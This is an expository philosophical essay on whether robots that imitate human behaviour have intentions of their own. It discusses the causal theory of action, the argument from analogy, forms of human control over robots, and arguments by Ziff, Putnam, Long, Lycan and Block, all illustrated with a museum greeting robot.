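# Whether robots that imitate human behaviour would be mistaken for agents with intentions

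## Behaviour, intention and the ways a person can control a robot

A humanoid robot has a human-like body, usually with a head and arms, and often a voice. Some can walk, turn towards whoever is speaking, and hold conversations. When a person does these things, other people assume that she intends to do them. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether a robot that did the same would also act intentionally, and psychologists have more recently begun to measure what people believe about robots they watch.

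In this debate, an intention is a state of being set on doing something, which explains and guides what one does. An agent acts on its own intentions, so a leaf blown by the wind is not an agent. Some philosophers use "agent" more broadly. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that anyone who starts from human intentional action will find it hard to account for simpler forms of agency. But the narrower sense is the relevant one when people ask whether a robot means to do what it does.

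Suppose a museum places a humanoid robot at its entrance, and the robot raises its right arm and says good morning whenever a visitor comes in. A psychologist could find out whether visitors take the robot for an agent by asking a hundred of them, but no number of interviews would settle whether they are right. The answers need careful interpretation even as evidence of what visitors believe, because a visitor may say that the robot "wants" to greet her only because this is a handy way to predict what it will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this practice the intentional stance.

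Being right is also different from being justified in a belief. A visitor may guess correctly by luck or be wrong despite excellent evidence, like the buyer of a very good forgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* similarly distinguishes how people come to ascribe mental states to others, which psychologists study in infants and adults, from the older philosophical problem of what justifies them in doing so.

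### An arm that rises and an arm that someone raises

Pacherie (2012), in *Action*, contrasts a woman raising her arm with her arm going up because a muscle spasms or because somebody pulls a string attached to her wrist. All three might look the same on film. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of a person's raising her arm once we take away the arm's upward movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this as the classic way of asking what makes something an action.

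The most widely accepted answer is the causal theory of action, which owes its modern form to Donald Davidson. In its simplest version, a movement is an action when the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. (The last four words exclude flukes, in which a desire sets off the desired movement by some accidental route.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a man called Larry to explain why Davidson held that reasons must cause the actions they explain. Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that he can get one at Gus's. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Davidson argued that Larry went for the haircut only because that desire caused him to go. Similarly, an observer can often find a belief and a desire that would make perfect sense of what a robot does,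 but that alone is not a reason to think that they produced the behaviour.

Davidson at first hoped to explain action with beliefs and desires alone. He later accepted that intentions are states in their own right, and most defenders of the theory now agree. Someone can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist will clean them, yet not go until she intends to. Pacherie lists what philosophers think intentions do. Once a person has formed one, she normally stops deliberating about whether to act and starts working out how. When the time comes, the intention starts the movement, guides it and allows her to correct it if it goes off course. Because these functions occur at different times, several philosophers distinguish an intention about the future from one that operates during the action, which Alfred Mele calls "distal" and "proximal" intentions. A distal intention leads to action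 only by first producing a proximal one, but a proximal intention can occur without a distal one, as when a person gets up and paces the room on impulse.

Philosophers have proposed alternatives to the causal theory. Some explain actions by their goals and deny that such explanations are causal. Others, following Elizabeth Anscombe, appeal to the special knowledge that people have of what they are doing. *On Action and Integration* (2025) discusses John Hyman's account, on which a human action results from the integrated operation of a person's cognitive and motor systems. None of these philosophers thinks that the visible path of an arm is enough to make its movement an action. On the causal theory, an observer who wants to know whether the museum's robot greets people or merely has an arm that goes up has to ask what caused the arm to go up and whose beliefs, desires and intentions, if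 anyone's, were among the causes.

### The argument from analogy

With human beings the same difficulty arises in principle, though it rarely troubles anyone in practice. Each person seems to know her own thoughts directly and everybody else's only through what they say and do. This is the problem of other minds, and the traditional reply to it is an argument from analogy. Matthews (1998), in *Augustine on Reasoning from One's Own Case*, found the argument in Augustine, but the version that philosophers usually cite is one that John Stuart Mill published in 1865. Suppose that Anna is reasoning about Ben:

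1. Anna notices a regular sequence in her own case. Something happens to her body, she has a feeling, and she behaves in a certain way: she burns her hand, feels pain and cries out.
2. She knows that in her own case the burn leads to the cry by way of the pain, and would not lead to it otherwise.
3. Ben has a body like hers.
4. When Ben burns his hand he cries out too. Anna can observe the burn and the cry, and they go together as regularly in him as in her, but she cannot observe anything in between.
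5. The same kind of link would explain the same regularity, and she has no need to suppose a different one.
6. So Ben, very probably, feels pain.

The inference that another being has a mind rests here on two things, a body like one's own and outward signs like one's own. Mill thought this inference as respectable as Newton's about gravity. Newton only had to show that the force that brings down an apple was enough to explain the planets' orbits, without proving that no other force could hold them there.

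Mill was writing about feelings, but his argument works equally well for intentions. Anna sees a friend, intends to greet him, and her arm goes up. When Ben sees a friend and his arm goes up, she can infer that he probably intended a greeting too. It is unsettled whether something could have intentions without any feelings. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, tentatively suggests that there is something it is like to be each intentional agent, but allows that some artificial systems may seem to be agents even though there is nothing it is like to be them.

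The museum's robot becomes relevant when Anna reasons from her own case to someone else's. It raises its arm when a visitor arrives, if anything more regularly than Ben does, but its body resembles hers only from the outside. Mill's two marks therefore occur together in human beings but not in a humanoid robot. Mill also offered a choice between two beliefs about other people, that they are alive or that they are automatons. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (Long, 2010) takes this wording as a sign that Mill thought being alive and having experiences went together. The choice doesn't help with a robot, because everyone agrees that it is a machine and not alive, but they disagree about whether this rules out a mind. In a passage quoted in *Notes to Other Minds* (Avramides, 2023), Descartes wondered whether the hats and coats before him might conceal automatic machines. Someone observing the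 robot already knows that it is a machine and wonders whether it also has a mind.

Critics of the argument from analogy object that it generalises from one case, Anna's own, and that she can never check the conclusion. Benham replies in *Analogies and Other Minds* that analogies can be uniquely suited to inference from a single instance. A point Alec Hyslop made in the argument's defence, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, matters more for robots. Like effects need not have like causes, so Anna cannot safely infer a similar mind from similar behaviour. She should rely instead on the principle that like causes have like effects. Physical states of her body produce her mental states, so similar physical states in Ben probably produce similar mental states in him. This version of the argument still works for Ben, but it gives very little support to the idea that a machine with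 motors and a processor has intentions, however well it imitates human behaviour. It also gives no support to the conclusion that the machine lacks them.

Many philosophers now say that minds are the best explanation of how other people behave. Robert Pargetter defended this view in 1984 and listed some alternatives he found implausible, including the hypothesis that God controls other people like puppets. A similar hypothesis about a robot is plausible, because a technician in the next room could be controlling it.

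### Defeaters

A teacher sees a pupil's arm go up and concludes that the pupil wants to ask a question. Then she notices a string running from the pupil's wrist to a classmate's hand. Philosophers call this new information a defeater, because it removes the support that evidence would otherwise give to a conclusion. The arm did go up, but the teacher can no longer infer from it what the pupil wants.

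A defeater of this sort does not prove the conclusion false. The pupil with the string on her wrist may still have a question. Some philosophers also use the word for direct evidence against the conclusion, such as the pupil saying that she has no question. A defeater can itself be overturned if, for example, the teacher looks again and sees that the string was slack the whole time. The raised arm is then evidence of a question again. If the string was taut and the teacher never notices, she may well be entitled to conclude that the pupil has a question and still be wrong.

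Much of the disagreement about robots is over which facts about them play the same role as the taut string. People usually propose facts about control.

### Five kinds of control

When people say that someone "controls" a robot, they may mean any of five arrangements. The robot at the museum door can illustrate them all.

The engineer who designs a robot decides how many joints its arm has and where its camera sits, and may also give it standing goals, such as keeping visitors near the entrance. This raises the question of whether a goal that comes from a maker can ever be the robot's own. It might remain a derived intention, a purpose that a thing has only because its maker or user has it, as a corkscrew has the purpose of opening bottles. O'Brien worries about a creature whose designer gave it all its desires and whose surroundings determine when those desires take effect. Such a creature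 seems to her to be a "site" of causal processes rather than a source of them, so she requires an intentional agent to have some independence from the desires it started with. She says the same of desires that come from biology, so the problem is not limited to machines.

Programming fixes a robot's responses in advance. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that the robot must raise its arm in greeting whenever its camera detects a person within three metres. That night, while she is asleep, a burglar breaks in and the arm rises. Davidson describes a similar case, in which a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view this is all one action, intentional when described as flipping the switch and unintentional when described as alerting the burglar. It is less clear whether the programmer unintentionally greeted her burglar, whether the robot greeted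 him, or whether nobody did. She had proximal intentions while typing the rule, but she was asleep when the arm rose. We therefore have to ask whether anything inside the robot functioned as a proximal intention at that moment and, if so, whether it counts as the robot's.

Adding chance to a computer's program may not give the computer control over what it does. O'Brien imagines a computer whose designer has given it a desire-like state. In a given situation, this state has an 80% chance of being inactive and a 20% chance of guiding what the computer does. The designer no longer directly determines the outcome, but O'Brien still doubts that the computer itself is exercising control.

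The museum may also be able to reprogram the robot at will, a power it has even if it never uses it. A robot that greets every visitor today might be made to turn its back on them tomorrow. If the museum could have made the same machine behave in any way it liked, it is unclear whether the robot's actual behaviour shows anything about what the robot intends. One may also doubt that an intention somebody else can delete overnight was ever the robot's own.

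An override lets a person stop or redirect, at any time, a robot that otherwise runs by itself. For example, a museum guard may carry a button that freezes the arm of a robot that greets visitors. If she presses it, the halt is her doing. Most days she does not press it, and she only allows the greeting to happen. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has much the same power over a pupil. How far the comparison holds is an open question, as is whether the unused button gives the guard a share in what the robot does or has no bearing on whose intention is behind it.

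Finally, an operator may control the museum's robot live, choosing each movement and remark as it happens. From a back room, she watches the entrance through the robot's camera, sees a visitor and pushes a lever to raise the arm. Here the operator certainly has a proximal intention, which starts the movement, and she adjusts the lever if the arm drifts. This looks like the string in the classroom, except that the pupil at the end of the string had a mind of her own, whatever her arm was doing. With the robot, one has to ask whether there is any intention besides the operator's, and whether the greeting is her own action, performed with a robot as she might perform it with a flag, or only something she brings about.

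Real robots often combine these arrangements. An operator may press a key marked "greet" and let the program work out the angle of every joint, and a guard with an override may also be able to take over the lever. The visitor at the door sees the arm go up, and it may go up the same way whether the operator chose that moment, the programmer wrote a rule months ago, or the guard was ready to override it.

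## A robot programmed to act in any way its maker likes

Suppose that the museum's robot slumps and sighs at closing time, as a tired attendant might. In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), the philosopher Paul Ziff argued that no robot could really be tired or have any other feeling, and that robots could not have intentions or purposes either. His reasons were that robots are not alive and that they do whatever their makers program them to do. These reasons are separate, because someone can reject the claim about life and still think that a programmed robot's intentions belong to its programmer.

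### Tired after lifting a feather

Ziff's argument from life is about language. He held that "feels tired", taken literally, applies only to living creatures, so saying that a robot feels tired is a contradiction. A robot can break down but cannot die, and in his view it cannot tire. He treated verbs that involve intention the same way. A robot might take a book from the museum shop but could not literally borrow one, and it might utter an apology without making one. According to Douglas Long, who later defended Ziff in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, Ziff thought that calling a robot conscious made no more sense than calling the number 17 conscious. Long stresses that Ziff was not predicting that engineers would find a conscious robot too difficult or expensive to build.

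For this reason better engineering cannot refute the argument. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate*, notes that Ziff did not rely on any particular technology, so that advances in robotics since his day do not by themselves answer him. But an argument about what words mean is vulnerable in another way, because competent speakers may disagree about the meaning. Michael Scriven, another philosopher, wrote in 1953 that life was a necessary condition of consciousness, and he had changed his mind by 1960. He now suggested building a robot that could not utter a falsehood, letting it absorb what great literature says about feelings, and asking it whether it had any. (It is hard to see how engineers could guarantee a truthful answer without already knowing what the truth was.)

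Ziff observed that what a robot does depends on the whim of its maker, who could program it to act tired after lifting a feather. This argument does not depend on the meaning of "alive". When an attendant slumps after carrying a heavy crate, her slump is evidence that she is tired, because carrying crates tires people and tired people slump. The robot slumps after carrying the crate because a programmer connected the two. The programmer could just as easily have made it slump after lifting a feather, or skip about after carrying the crate. So the slump shows what the programmer chose, not how the robot feels. Long adds that a sensible choice would not help. A robot that slumps only after heavy work is more convincing, but it still slumps because it was programmed to.

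So far this is a defeater, like the string on the pupil's wrist. Ziff concluded something stronger, that there are no psychological truths about robots at all, only truths about the people who make them. The feather example does not establish that. A maker might build a machine that really did get tired, then program it to slump whenever it lifted a feather. The slump would not be evidence of tiredness, but the machine would still sometimes be tired. To rule this out, Ziff needs his argument from life or some other reason to think that robots have no psychological states.

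The truths about the makers that Ziff had in mind concern their intentions. The programmer need not be tired when the robot slumps, but the slump reveals an intention of hers, perhaps to amuse the visitors or to make them go home. Similarly, a greeting that she programmed months ago may show that she wanted visitors to feel welcome. On Ziff's view, that is the only intention an observer could find in the greeting.

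*Professor Ziff on robots*, by J. J. C. Smart, and *Robots incorporated*, by Ninian Smart, appeared as two-page replies in the same journal that April. A much longer discussion followed five years later.

### Oscar

Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, asked whether a robot could be conscious, mainly because he hoped a borderline case would clarify how people talk about one another. He imagined a robot called Oscar who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the two have the same psychology. The simplest and most revealing account of Oscar's behaviour uses the same psychological states, such as beliefs and preferences, as the best account of ours, and connects them by the same laws.

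Obeying the same psychological laws as a person is a much stronger condition than behaving like one. Two sisters may obey the same laws and behave quite differently, and a robot might match a person's movements for a whole afternoon without obeying any of the laws that govern hers. Knowing the laws requires knowing how a member of the species would behave under the widest possible range of conditions. The robot's material makes no difference. If the human brain were simply a network of neurons with a certain program, a similar network of electronic switches would have exactly the same psychology.

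Putnam did not think this settled whether Oscar was conscious. Claude Shannon built his mechanical mice to obey the laws of a theory of conditioning, and they did, but nobody thinks they were conscious. Putnam therefore wrote that Oscar has "sensations", in quotation marks, and left open whether Oscar really has them. One might similarly write that Oscar "intends" to greet a visitor.

Even with the quotation marks, Oscar is very different from the robot that slumps after lifting a feather. Putnam held that we can describe psychological states only through their relations to one another as well as to behaviour. A person who wants to answer a question, for example, will do so if she knows the answer and there is nothing she wants more. Oscar's internal states are related like this too, whereas in the other robot, lifting the feather triggers the slump directly.

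Putnam used Oscar to answer several arguments against robot consciousness. According to the phonograph-record argument, a robot merely plays back behaviour, as a record plays music, and anyone who laughs at its joke is appreciating the programmer's wit. Putnam conceded that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were merely a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail. (A machine that stores an answer to every possible question would be an extreme version.) But such a robot could never learn anything its programmer did not know, so it would not be psychologically isomorphic to her. Oscar might begin as helpless as a newborn and grow up among people. When he eventually makes a joke, the programmer may never have thought of it, because what she invented was a system that could produce new jokes.

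This is a good answer to Ziff's claim that the psychological truths concern only the makers. If Oscar jokes about a museum director whom his programmer never met, nothing she had in mind will explain why he made that joke. But the joke's novelty only rules out that explanation; it doesn't show that something in Oscar's mind explains the joke. A kaleidoscope produces patterns that its maker never imagined, and nobody supposes that it meant to produce them. Putnam's case for treating Oscar differently has to rest on how Oscar's internal states are organised.

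The reprogramming argument is that a robot has no real character, since somebody could at any time reprogram it to behave in the opposite way. Its proponents add that a human being whose responses a surgeon had replaced with a completely predetermined set would be a monster and no longer fully human. Putnam replied that they assume programmed behaviour is predictable and lacks spontaneity. A surgeon who turned a criminal into a good citizen, but left him able to learn and change, and perhaps even to become a criminal again, would not have created a monster. The robot Oscar can be changed in this way to exactly the same extent as a human being, because he has the same psychology.

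That last point is true of Oscar because Putnam imagined him that way, but it would not be true of a museum robot whose manner a technician can reverse by replacing one file. Putnam showed that a robot need not be easier to remake than a person, but he did not show that being easier to remake would make no difference.

Putnam's most general objection was that such arguments rely on two facts about robots, that they are artefacts and that they are deterministic physical systems whose behaviour a designer selected in advance. Human beings, he said, only happen not to be like this. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and had anticipated everything we ever say, we would have to conclude by these arguments that we were not conscious, which he took to be absurd. Some imaginable robots also lack at least one of these properties, so the arguments might rule out consciousness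 in human beings but not in those robots.

The thought experiment works at least as well for intentions. A woman who learns that her creators planned every one of her greetings may decide that she was less free than she thought, but she would hardly decide that she had never meant to greet anybody. If that is right, a person can intend to do something even when someone else has fixed that she will do it, so the programming argument needs a further premise about what the robot lacks.

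### Baier's jangling robot

Kurt Baier had already made a version of the reprogramming argument against Putnam, about pleasure and pain, in an unpublished paper of 1962. Baier said that some experiences are intrinsically painful, and that he could not conceive of somebody else having exactly the same experience but finding it pleasant. If a robot acts pleased whenever a certain part of its anatomy jangles, however, a programmer could change it to act hurt instead. The same physical state would then go with the opposite apparent feeling, so that state cannot be intrinsically pleasant or painful, and the robot has nothing that corresponds to a real pleasure or pain.

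Putnam replied that this depends on which physical state one picks. If human pain corresponded to something peripheral, a surgeon might be able to rewire the brain so that the same event went with pleasure. But a feeling might correspond to a highly structured state of the whole brain, and then it may well be impossible to keep that state and give it the opposite role. The same is true of a robot. Putnam also said that it was not evident to him from examining his own experience that any sensations were intrinsically pleasant or painful.

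His first reply is even more persuasive for intentions, if what makes a state an intention is largely what it does. Suppose the museum's robot has a state that makes it approach each visitor, raise its arm, and correct the arm if it drifts. A programmer then alters the robot so that the same camera signal makes it back away. She has replaced whatever was guiding the greeting, rather than keeping the same intention and reversing its effects. The camera signal stayed the same, but it was never a candidate for the intention, just as the jangle was never a good candidate for the pleasure.

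Baier's other objection concerned reasons for speaking. When I say that something looks red to me, I say it because I know that I am having the sensation, not merely because the sensation sets off the words. A robot, he said, utters the words because an internal switch causes it to. Putnam agreed that this would be a poor account of how people report sensations, but he thought it an equally poor account of Oscar. Unlike a doorbell's button, Oscar's switch produces the words only in combination with other states, such as "understanding" the words and "wishing" to tell somebody, though Putnam kept these terms in quotation marks.

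### Few good arguments on either side

Putnam rejected the arguments against Oscar's consciousness but admitted that arguments for it seemed "just about nonexistent". Some materialists held that a sensation of red is a brain process. Even if they were right, Oscar may have no brain processes, since electronic switches could perform the same functions. One might answer that the sensation is a broader state, which a brain process realises in people and a switch realises in Oscar, but the theory gives no reason to identify the sensation with this broader state rather than with the brain process.

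A more promising idea was that words such as "anger" get their meaning from an everyday psychological theory. This theory says, for example, that insults tend to provoke anger and that angry people behave aggressively unless they restrain themselves. If so, the words should apply to Oscar in the ordinary sense, because the theory is as true of him as of us. Putnam objected that this would make "I am in pain" partly a hypothesis, which studies of other people might refute. It would even make sense to say "I think that I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure". People use such words to report their own states, and he thought this use contributes to their meaning.

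It matters here whether one is asking about pains or intentions. A person in severe pain doesn't doubt that she has it, but she may well wonder whether she really intends to leave her job or only likes to say so, and she may find out by noticing that she never looks for another one. It is therefore less strange to think that the word "intention" gets its meaning from the part intentions play in deliberation and action than to think something similar about "pain". Similarly, McLaughlin and Rose think, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, that material composition might matter to feeling in a way that it doesn't matter to intelligence. McLaughlin favours the view that a silicon robot could not possibly feel anything, yet he has argued that human-level intelligence and self-consciousness do not require feeling. Someone who agrees with him could accept everything Ziff said about tiredness and still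 believe that a robot might intend to greet visitors.

Putnam also discussed a different argument that Ziff had put to him in conversation. If something in a garden looks and grows like a flower, but taking it apart reveals gears and vacuum tubes, we will call it a clever mechanism and not an unusual plant. Ziff argued that a thing's structure decides whether it is alive, and that something that is not alive cannot be conscious. Putnam answered that plants don't do much, so we naturally judge them by their structure. With something that acts like an animal or a person, the organisation of its behaviour should count for more. He added that people can imagine a robot in love or mad with power, whether or not it is absurd to do so, whereas they cannot imagine a married bachelor. That suggests Ziff was wrong to find a contradiction in the idea of a living robot, but not that any robot is alive.

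Putnam concluded that "Is Oscar conscious?" has no correct answer until people decide whether to treat robots like him as fellow members of their linguistic community. If they do, they can find out whether Oscar is conscious the same way they do with each other, but if they refuse, nothing will count as his being conscious. He preferred to include robots, because discriminating between hard and soft bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating between skin colours. *Mere Robots and Others*, the comment printed after his paper, accuses him of being too ready to give robots the vote.

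Leaving the question to a decision is a problem because people would want reasons for deciding either way. An obvious reason for admitting Oscar to the linguistic community would be that he means what he says, but whether he does is part of what they wanted to know.

### A fly and a mechanical beetle

Ziff said little about why life should matter so much. Long tried to explain it, starting from Wittgenstein, who invites the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. It is hard to see how anyone could even get the idea, but with a wriggling fly the notion of pain seems able to get a foothold. To ask what makes the difference, Long imagines a toy beetle with tiny jointed legs that runs on a watch battery and crawls quite realistically across the table. Once we know what it is, he says, its movements give the notion of pain no foothold at all.

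Long concludes that the fly's movements mean something to us because of what we know about flies. They search for food and avoid capture because of needs they have as living things. Knowing this, we can see the wriggling as an attempt to get free. An industrial robot may repeatedly "try" to weld a badly positioned joint and fail, but Long thinks that any frustrated intentions are those of the people running the production line. He calls the purposive movement of living things animate behaviour, and claims that only animate behaviour entitles an observer to attribute mental states.

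The beetle is not a fair test of this claim, because it is far simpler than the fly as well as not being alive. It would crawl off the edge of the table, and it would not struggle if somebody held it down. To find out whether life is what matters, we would have to compare the fly with a machine that fed itself, avoided capture and changed its tactics when they failed. I suspect many people would see at least some basis for attributing a mind to such a machine. Long acknowledges a similar objection, that people may refuse to attribute minds to machines only because the machines they know are crude.

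Wittgenstein's own view is unclear. He wrote that we can say something sees or is conscious only if it is a living human being, or resembles or behaves like one. Whether this includes robots depends on what counts as behaving like a human being. Oswald Hanfling thought that a sufficiently lifelike android would qualify. Long cites other passages, including one in which Wittgenstein says that "a machine thinks" seems as nonsensical as asking whether the number 3 has a colour. But Wittgenstein also observed that people say that dolls think, and Long admits that quoting him will not settle the question.

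Long found better support in the work of his colleague Jay Rosenberg, who disagreed with him. Rosenberg believed that a machine could in principle be rational and even a person, and he called it "protoplasmic chauvinism" to insist that such a being must be made of flesh. But he denied that ELIZA understood anything. ELIZA was a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning key words from what people typed into questions. Rosenberg argued that a human therapist says things for reasons, because she is trying to help. He thought ELIZA's deepest failing was that it could not care, and that it had no goals or interests that could give it such reasons.

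Rosenberg thought that we cannot even tell what somebody is doing unless we know the point of it. People were right to be suspicious of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to count, because nobody could say what use a horse would have for arithmetic. The chimpanzees Sarah and Washoe were more convincing because they used signs to communicate about things that mattered to them, such as bananas, tickling and car rides. A museum attendant who says good morning may want to be kind or to keep her job, but it is much harder to say what purpose a greeting would serve for the museum's robot.

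Rosenberg expected that engineers might one day build machines with interests of their own. Long doubts it. We can build a robot that recharges itself and becomes aggressive when somebody gets in the way, but he says its smooth running is our concern, not the robot's.

### An android that no one could tell from a person

William Lycan imagined an android called Harry, who looks entirely human and behaves in all circumstances like a rather talented adult of the late twentieth century. Lycan thought that Harry gives us the same behavioural evidence of a mind as anyone else does. Anyone who denies that Harry has a mind must therefore explain what defeats that evidence, and in Lycan's view the fact that Harry is not alive doesn't defeat it.

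Long answers that the evidence is not the same. An accomplished actor can behave as if he were in anguish without feeling any, and Harry is a kind of puppet with electronic strings. This is a reasonable point about anguish, but it doesn't apply well to intention. The actor is not grieving, but he certainly intends to sob, and the intention is his even if the playwright scripted the sob. If Harry is like an actor, he lacks the feelings he displays but has at least some intentions of his own. If he is only a puppet, he lacks both, but the comparison with the actor doesn't show that.

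Hanfling imagines an android, Edward, who has lived among people for years, with a steady job and the respect of his colleagues. One day Edward reveals that he is artificial. Hanfling thought that we would not take back everything we had said about Edward's feelings, and that anyone who claimed to would be like a philosopher who claims to doubt that other people have minds but treats them normally. Long suspects that we would go on believing in Edward's feelings mainly because we would not believe his confession. Edward might have to take himself apart in front of us to convince us, and then we might well change our minds about his feelings.

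Both are guesses about what people would do, and people might do either without being entitled to it. Hanfling had a reply to this. He held that we do not attribute feelings on the basis of evidence and that no contrary evidence can refute us. If that were true, no defeater could undermine these attributions. But people sometimes withdraw them when they learn more, as they would with the toy beetle. It seems more likely that Edward's colleagues had evidence all along and never needed to think about it.

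Lycan and Long also disagree about whether it matters where purposes come from. Lycan saw no reason why a purpose that engineers had given Harry should count for less than one that arose naturally. Dennett went further and described the human brain as an artefact too, with purposes that come from natural selection. Long replies that the origin matters because it shows whose purposes they are. Harry's maker is a person with her own purposes, and Harry serves those purposes.

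But Long does not hold to this when the artefact is alive. Lycan asked him to consider Hubert, a molecular duplicate of a real person whom scientists assemble from synthetic human cells. Long accepts that Hubert would have a mind, provided the cells formed a growing and functioning organism, even if somebody had carefully designed him by genetic manipulation. McLaughlin and Rose judge the same of Art, a baby who develops from a sperm and an egg that a laboratory has built from basic molecules.

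Suppose that the designers chose Hubert's genes so that he would enjoy welcoming strangers, because they wanted somebody to stand at the museum door. By Long's own standard, Hubert's greetings would still express Hubert's intentions. Desires selected by a designer therefore do not always belong to the designer. Long's remaining reason for denying that Harry has intentions is that Harry is not alive, so the argument about the maker's whim reduces to the argument from life.

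McLaughlin and Rose reject the argument from life. They point out that living things were once the only things known to fly, yet an aeroplane flew in 1903. They see nothing in the concepts of thinking or feeling that rules out things made of silicon and steel, though they leave open whether the laws of nature do.

Lycan's hardest case for Long is Henrietta, a woman with a disease of the nervous system. Surgeons gradually replace her neurons with electronic parts that do the same work, and her intelligence, personality and poetic abilities stay unchanged. Long is prepared to say that she keeps her mental states as long as most of her remains organic. If the surgeons replaced everything, he thinks the result might well be "cold and dead inside", since it could no longer have a genuine interest in food, water or friends. He may be right about food and water, which the android would no longer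 need. But if Henrietta intended, before the last operation, to finish a poem, and the android then finishes it, the loss of biological needs doesn't explain why that intention would have disappeared.

Long allows people to say that a robot "wants" something if they use the word in a secondary sense, as children do when they say that a doll is in pain. Engineers sometimes write this way deliberately. One group in Utrecht defined a robot's "fear" as the belief that a plan will not achieve its goal, which is useful because it prompts the robot to try something else. Long also considers the possibility that people will live with androids for so long that they extend the concept of a mind to include them, but he thinks this is neither inevitable nor required.

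### When the robot learns for itself

Some philosophers think that learning could make no difference, because no machine that runs on rules could form an intention. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) examines an argument of this kind that Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. Baker used an account on which intending to do something means thinking "I shall do it" and endorsing that thought. This requires thinking of oneself as "I", not just as someone who fits a description. Oedipus, for example, could demand that somebody find the killer of Laius without realising that he was demanding his own capture. Baker argued that no amount of third-person information about someone compels the conclusion "I am that person", and that a computer can only process information by rules.

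Berkich replies that this account asks too much even of people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree without first thinking "I shall climb this tree". On Davidson's causal account, it is enough that he climbs because he wants to escape and believes that climbing will let him. The belief has to be about him, but he can have it without thinking of himself as "I". Baker later granted something similar for animals. A dog that wants its bone, and digs where the bone is, reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. This removes one obstacle for robots, but a robot would still need beliefs, and Davidson did not think that even animals had those.

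If we don't rule out learning as irrelevant from the start, we can return to Ziff. Suppose the museum gives its robot the goal of keeping visitors near the entrance and lets it learn how. After some months, it starts crouching when it greets children, though nobody programmed it to. It crouches because children stayed longer when it did, and it would stop if they began to leave sooner.

The feather is no longer a good comparison. The programmer did not choose the crouch on a whim, and she may be as surprised by it as anyone. The crouch also depends on what the robot has learned about children and on the goal it serves, while the slump had no such connections. This does not prove that the robot intends to keep the children there, but the programmer's involvement no longer prevents the crouch from counting as evidence that it does. Lycan pointed out that physical defects, bugs and randomisers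 would also make Harry unpredictable, but Long is right that these do little to show that Harry has a mind of his own. A household robot that becomes rude to its owners may only have a fault in its circuits. The crouch is better evidence because the robot would stop crouching if that no longer worked.

The goal still came from the museum, and Long would say that whatever the robot learns merely serves its designers' purposes. But an attendant who greets visitors only because the museum told her to still has her own intention to greet them. Long could reply that she had her own reasons for doing what the museum wanted, such as her wages, and that the robot has none. That difference is real, but it would count against the robot's intentions only if pursuing a goal intentionally required a further reason for having it. People do not seem to meet that condition either, since most of us never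 had a reason for starting to like company.

The museum could also give the robot a new goal tonight. Months of observation would then be a poor guide to what it will do tomorrow, and an observer who knew that the museum often did this should be cautious, though the new goal would not change what made the robot crouch this morning.

Learning doesn't always weaken Ziff's argument, however. Suppose the robot learned its manners from a thousand hours of film of human attendants, and was trained until its movements matched theirs. It now slumps at closing time. No programmer wrote a rule for this, and perhaps none noticed that the attendants slumped. Yet the slump is no better evidence of tiredness than it was when somebody programmed it. The attendants slumped because they were tired, but the robot slumps because it learned to copy them. It might greet visitors for the same reason. To find out,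 an engineer would have to put the robot in a situation that the films did not include, where copying an attendant and getting a visitor to stay would require different movements.

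## A machine that looks up every answer

An engineer can use that test because a thousand hours of film leave out many situations. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose makers had covered every situation. It would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block argued that it would still have no intelligence. He was attacking a view of machine intelligence that people often trace to Alan Turing.

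### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator. Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?" He thought it absurd to answer that question by studying how people use the word "think", which would amount to taking a Gallup poll. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

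According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing claimed only that we have good grounds to think a machine intelligent if it can hold such a conversation. Other people used the game to define intelligence as the ability to pass it.

Block thought that relying on an interrogator weakened this definition. A good interrogator might recognise a truly intelligent machine by its machine-like style, and a naive one is easy to fool. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block recalls that five of the ten judges at a 1991 contest in Boston, where he was a referee, took a descendant of ELIZA for a human being. He therefore removed the interrogator and stated the view he meant to refute in the strongest form he could find, which defines intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because someone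 who is paralysed, or who would rather not talk, may still be intelligent. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, which a dull person has as well as a clever one.

### How the machine works

Each conversation with the machine needs a time limit, say an hour. A person can type only so many characters in an hour, and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.

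1. The programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour.
2. They delete each one in which the second party fails to make sense, and store the rest in the machine.
3. Somebody types a remark. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line.
4. The person answers. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with these three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. It carries on like this until the hour is over.

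Block also described a smaller version, in which the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to everything a person might type next, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bubbles would if her strange nephew had sat her down at a teletype. When someone asks her to explain general relativity, she tells them to ask her nephew, who is the professor. When someone types gibberish, she says that her nephew warned her about weird messages. Block explained in an online comment in 2010 that the programmers provide a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces that anyone could type, so they don't have to guess what a cunning questioner will think of.

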